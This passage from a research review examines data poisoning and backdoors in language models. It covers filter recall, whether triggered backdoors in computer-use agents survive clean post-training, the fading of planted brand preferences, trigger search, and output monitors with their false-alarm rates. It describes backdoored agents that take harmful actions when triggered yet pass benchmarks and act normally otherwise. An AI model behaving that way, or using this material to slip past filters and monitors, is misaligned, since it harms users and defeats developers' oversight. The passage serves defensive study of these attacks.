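The last column of the table uses the average recall of *TraceGuard* (2026), a research filter for data that pairs images with text. Its recall never fell below 90 per cent across 19 poisoned datasets, while the next best filter averaged 46.9 per cent. It flagged an average of 5.4 per cent of the clean data. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with its average rates would flag 246 poisoned documents and about 5.4 million clean ones. The developer could discard all of them, but there would be too many to read through to find out that an attack had happened.

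A filter can remove most poisoned pages without being good at detecting poison. When Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in web page comments, an open pipeline's filters removed about 94.5 per cent of the affected pages. They also removed about 93 per cent of the pages with ordinary comments, so they were mostly rejecting poor pages and hardly detecting the poison.

### Clean training after the poison

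Developers choose data for post-training, including fine-tuning, much more carefully than pre-training data. An attacker who can poison only the pre-training data therefore needs the backdoor to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, but they left open whether one would survive realistic post-training.

Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned only the data for this stage. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by issuing commands, first with worked examples, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded commands that completed a task.

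The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, ran each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once. The table shows the results after all post-training, with 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data poisoned. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

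| Parameters | Success with trigger type A (%) | Success with trigger type B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it was. In single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model took the harmful action 50.9 per cent of the time with type A and 1.8 per cent with type B. If every request had been equally susceptible to type B, 32 attempts would have succeeded on around 40 per cent of requests, but they succeeded on only 10.5 per cent. The backdoor must therefore have worked fairly often on a small group of requests and rarely or never on the rest. Success also varied widely between training runs, from 24 to 84 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with type A.

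Clean training on worked examples made the backdoor work more often. With type A, its success rate in the largest model rose from 30.2 per cent after pre-training to 92.0 per cent after this first stage, and the later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower initial rate to the pre-trained model not yet having learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model could therefore seriously underestimate the danger.

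Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. After post-training, poisoned and clean models produced correct commands about equally well, and the poisoned ones almost never took the harmful action without the trigger.

These results required a lot of poison. In this corpus, 0.1 per cent is about half a million documents, or the entire shard of one worker in 1,000. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, once each, with the largest model and type B. The success rate was 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data. With 2,500 documents, the action appeared for about 14 requests in 1,000, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never appeared on the same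 tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but a single run is weak evidence of how often 2,500 documents would be enough. Since 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs, clean post-training may still defeat the smallest attacks, at least for this behaviour.

The finding that larger models are more vulnerable is also less certain at low doses. With 50,000 documents and type B, the success rate was 0.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 per cent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 per cent at 4 billion. These were single runs on corpora of different sizes, so they neither support nor refute the trend.

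### Why larger models forgot more in another study

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues reported the opposite trend. They pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing a planted preference for one company or its products over a rival's, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured the preference by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how much 0.1 per cent poison raised the preference above a clean model's.

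| Parameters | Increase after pre-training (points) | Increase after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models absorbed the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. This pattern was less clear with a hundredth as much poison. After fine-tuning, an increase of 1.8 points remained in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, although the largest had started with a much bigger increase.

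The most important difference between the two studies is probably that only the agents' backdoor had a trigger. Without one, the planted preference affected ordinary answers, which are what fine-tuning changes. The backdoor affected inputs that clean post-training is unlikely to contain, so little in that training would have contradicted it, as with the parameter φ in the rating model.

The trigger helps to explain why one behaviour lasted better than the other, but not why model size had opposite effects on them. One untested explanation is that larger models learn more from post-training as well as from poison. In the study by Graf and colleagues, learning more from clean conversations would erase more of the preference. The agents, however, would become better at acting on requests, an ability the backdoor also needed.

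Another difference is that Hu and colleagues counted a behaviour if it appeared once in 32 attempts, whereas Graf and colleagues measured a shift in probabilities. This difference cannot be the whole reason, because the agents' success rate with type A also rose with size in single attempts, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent.

The amount of training text also differed. The agents all began with 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter throughout, so their larger models saw more poison in total but kept less of it. The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. An experiment that planted both behaviours in the same models, with the same post-training, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

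A backdoor from corrupted computation can also survive later training. In the decentralised fine-tuning experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the backdoor still worked in 60 per cent of cases after safety training. That figure cannot be compared with the results for poisoned data, because the model, the behaviour and the later training were different. None of these studies planted the same backdoor through both corrupted computation and poisoned data and compared how long each lasted. In principle, whether a backdoor survives depends on the parameters the attack leaves behind, however they were produced. A tamperer has more freedom to choose those parameters, so might be able to make a backdoor last longer, but this is conjecture.

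### Testing for a backdoor

A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger has to find it or notice some other sign of the backdoor. To see how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

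The best method added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to a set of test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows that a tester can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one.

Finding a backdoor's trigger gets much harder as the trigger gets longer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a tester could try every token. But there are 22.5 billion pairs, and trying each on 150 prompts would take more than three trillion runs. Searches guided by gradients never found the planted trigger. They found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. In some models nearly any string worked, which hid the trigger completely. Hughes and colleagues point out, though,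 that a model so easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

They inserted these backdoors through fine-tuning, usually with 10 per cent of the examples poisoned. A backdoor inserted through a few hundred poisoned pre-training documents might be harder to find.

Another approach is to let the model generate text freely and check whether it repeats any poison it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on one backdoored model. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

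Questioning the model has similar limits. Audits by Draganov and colleagues sometimes revealed a planted preference that was always active, but they did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Looking inside the model is more promising once someone knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they knew what to compare. A developer who discovered a trigger by other means could perhaps use such features to block it, but there is not yet a way to use them to discover an unknown trigger.

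### Monitoring the deployed model

Monitoring has one advantage over testing, which is that it doesn't require guessing the trigger. An attacker or an unsuspecting user supplies the trigger, and the monitor only has to detect that something has gone wrong.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. A model that has learned to reproduce one fixed text tends to assign every token in it a probability close to 1, whereas ordinary writing contains points where several continuations are plausible. *ConfGuard* raises an alarm after a long enough run of these high-probability tokens. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it caught on average between 97 and 99 per cent of triggered outputs, depending on the dataset, and increased response time by 0.4 per cent.

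False alarms are a bigger problem. They averaged between 1.65 and 7.8 per cent on that model and reached 18.6 per cent on one dataset with another model. If one request in a million contained the trigger, even the lowest of these rates would produce about 16,500 false alarms for each request that contained it. Wang and colleagues also tested only backdoors with a fixed output, which they planted by poisoning 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code that differs each time may not produce the same run of certainty.

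Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before it can do harm. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, require a person to approve risky commands, or have another model screen commands before they run. They propose these measures but did not test them against their backdoor. The same controls would apply to a backdoor planted by a false gradient.

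Such controls work best against harmful actions that the agent never needs to take. They are less useful if the action resembles legitimate work, and they offer little protection against a chatbot that only gives biased advice. A blocked command could also expose the trigger. If the developer has kept a committed copy of the training data, they can then search it for the documents that taught the model to respond to that trigger.
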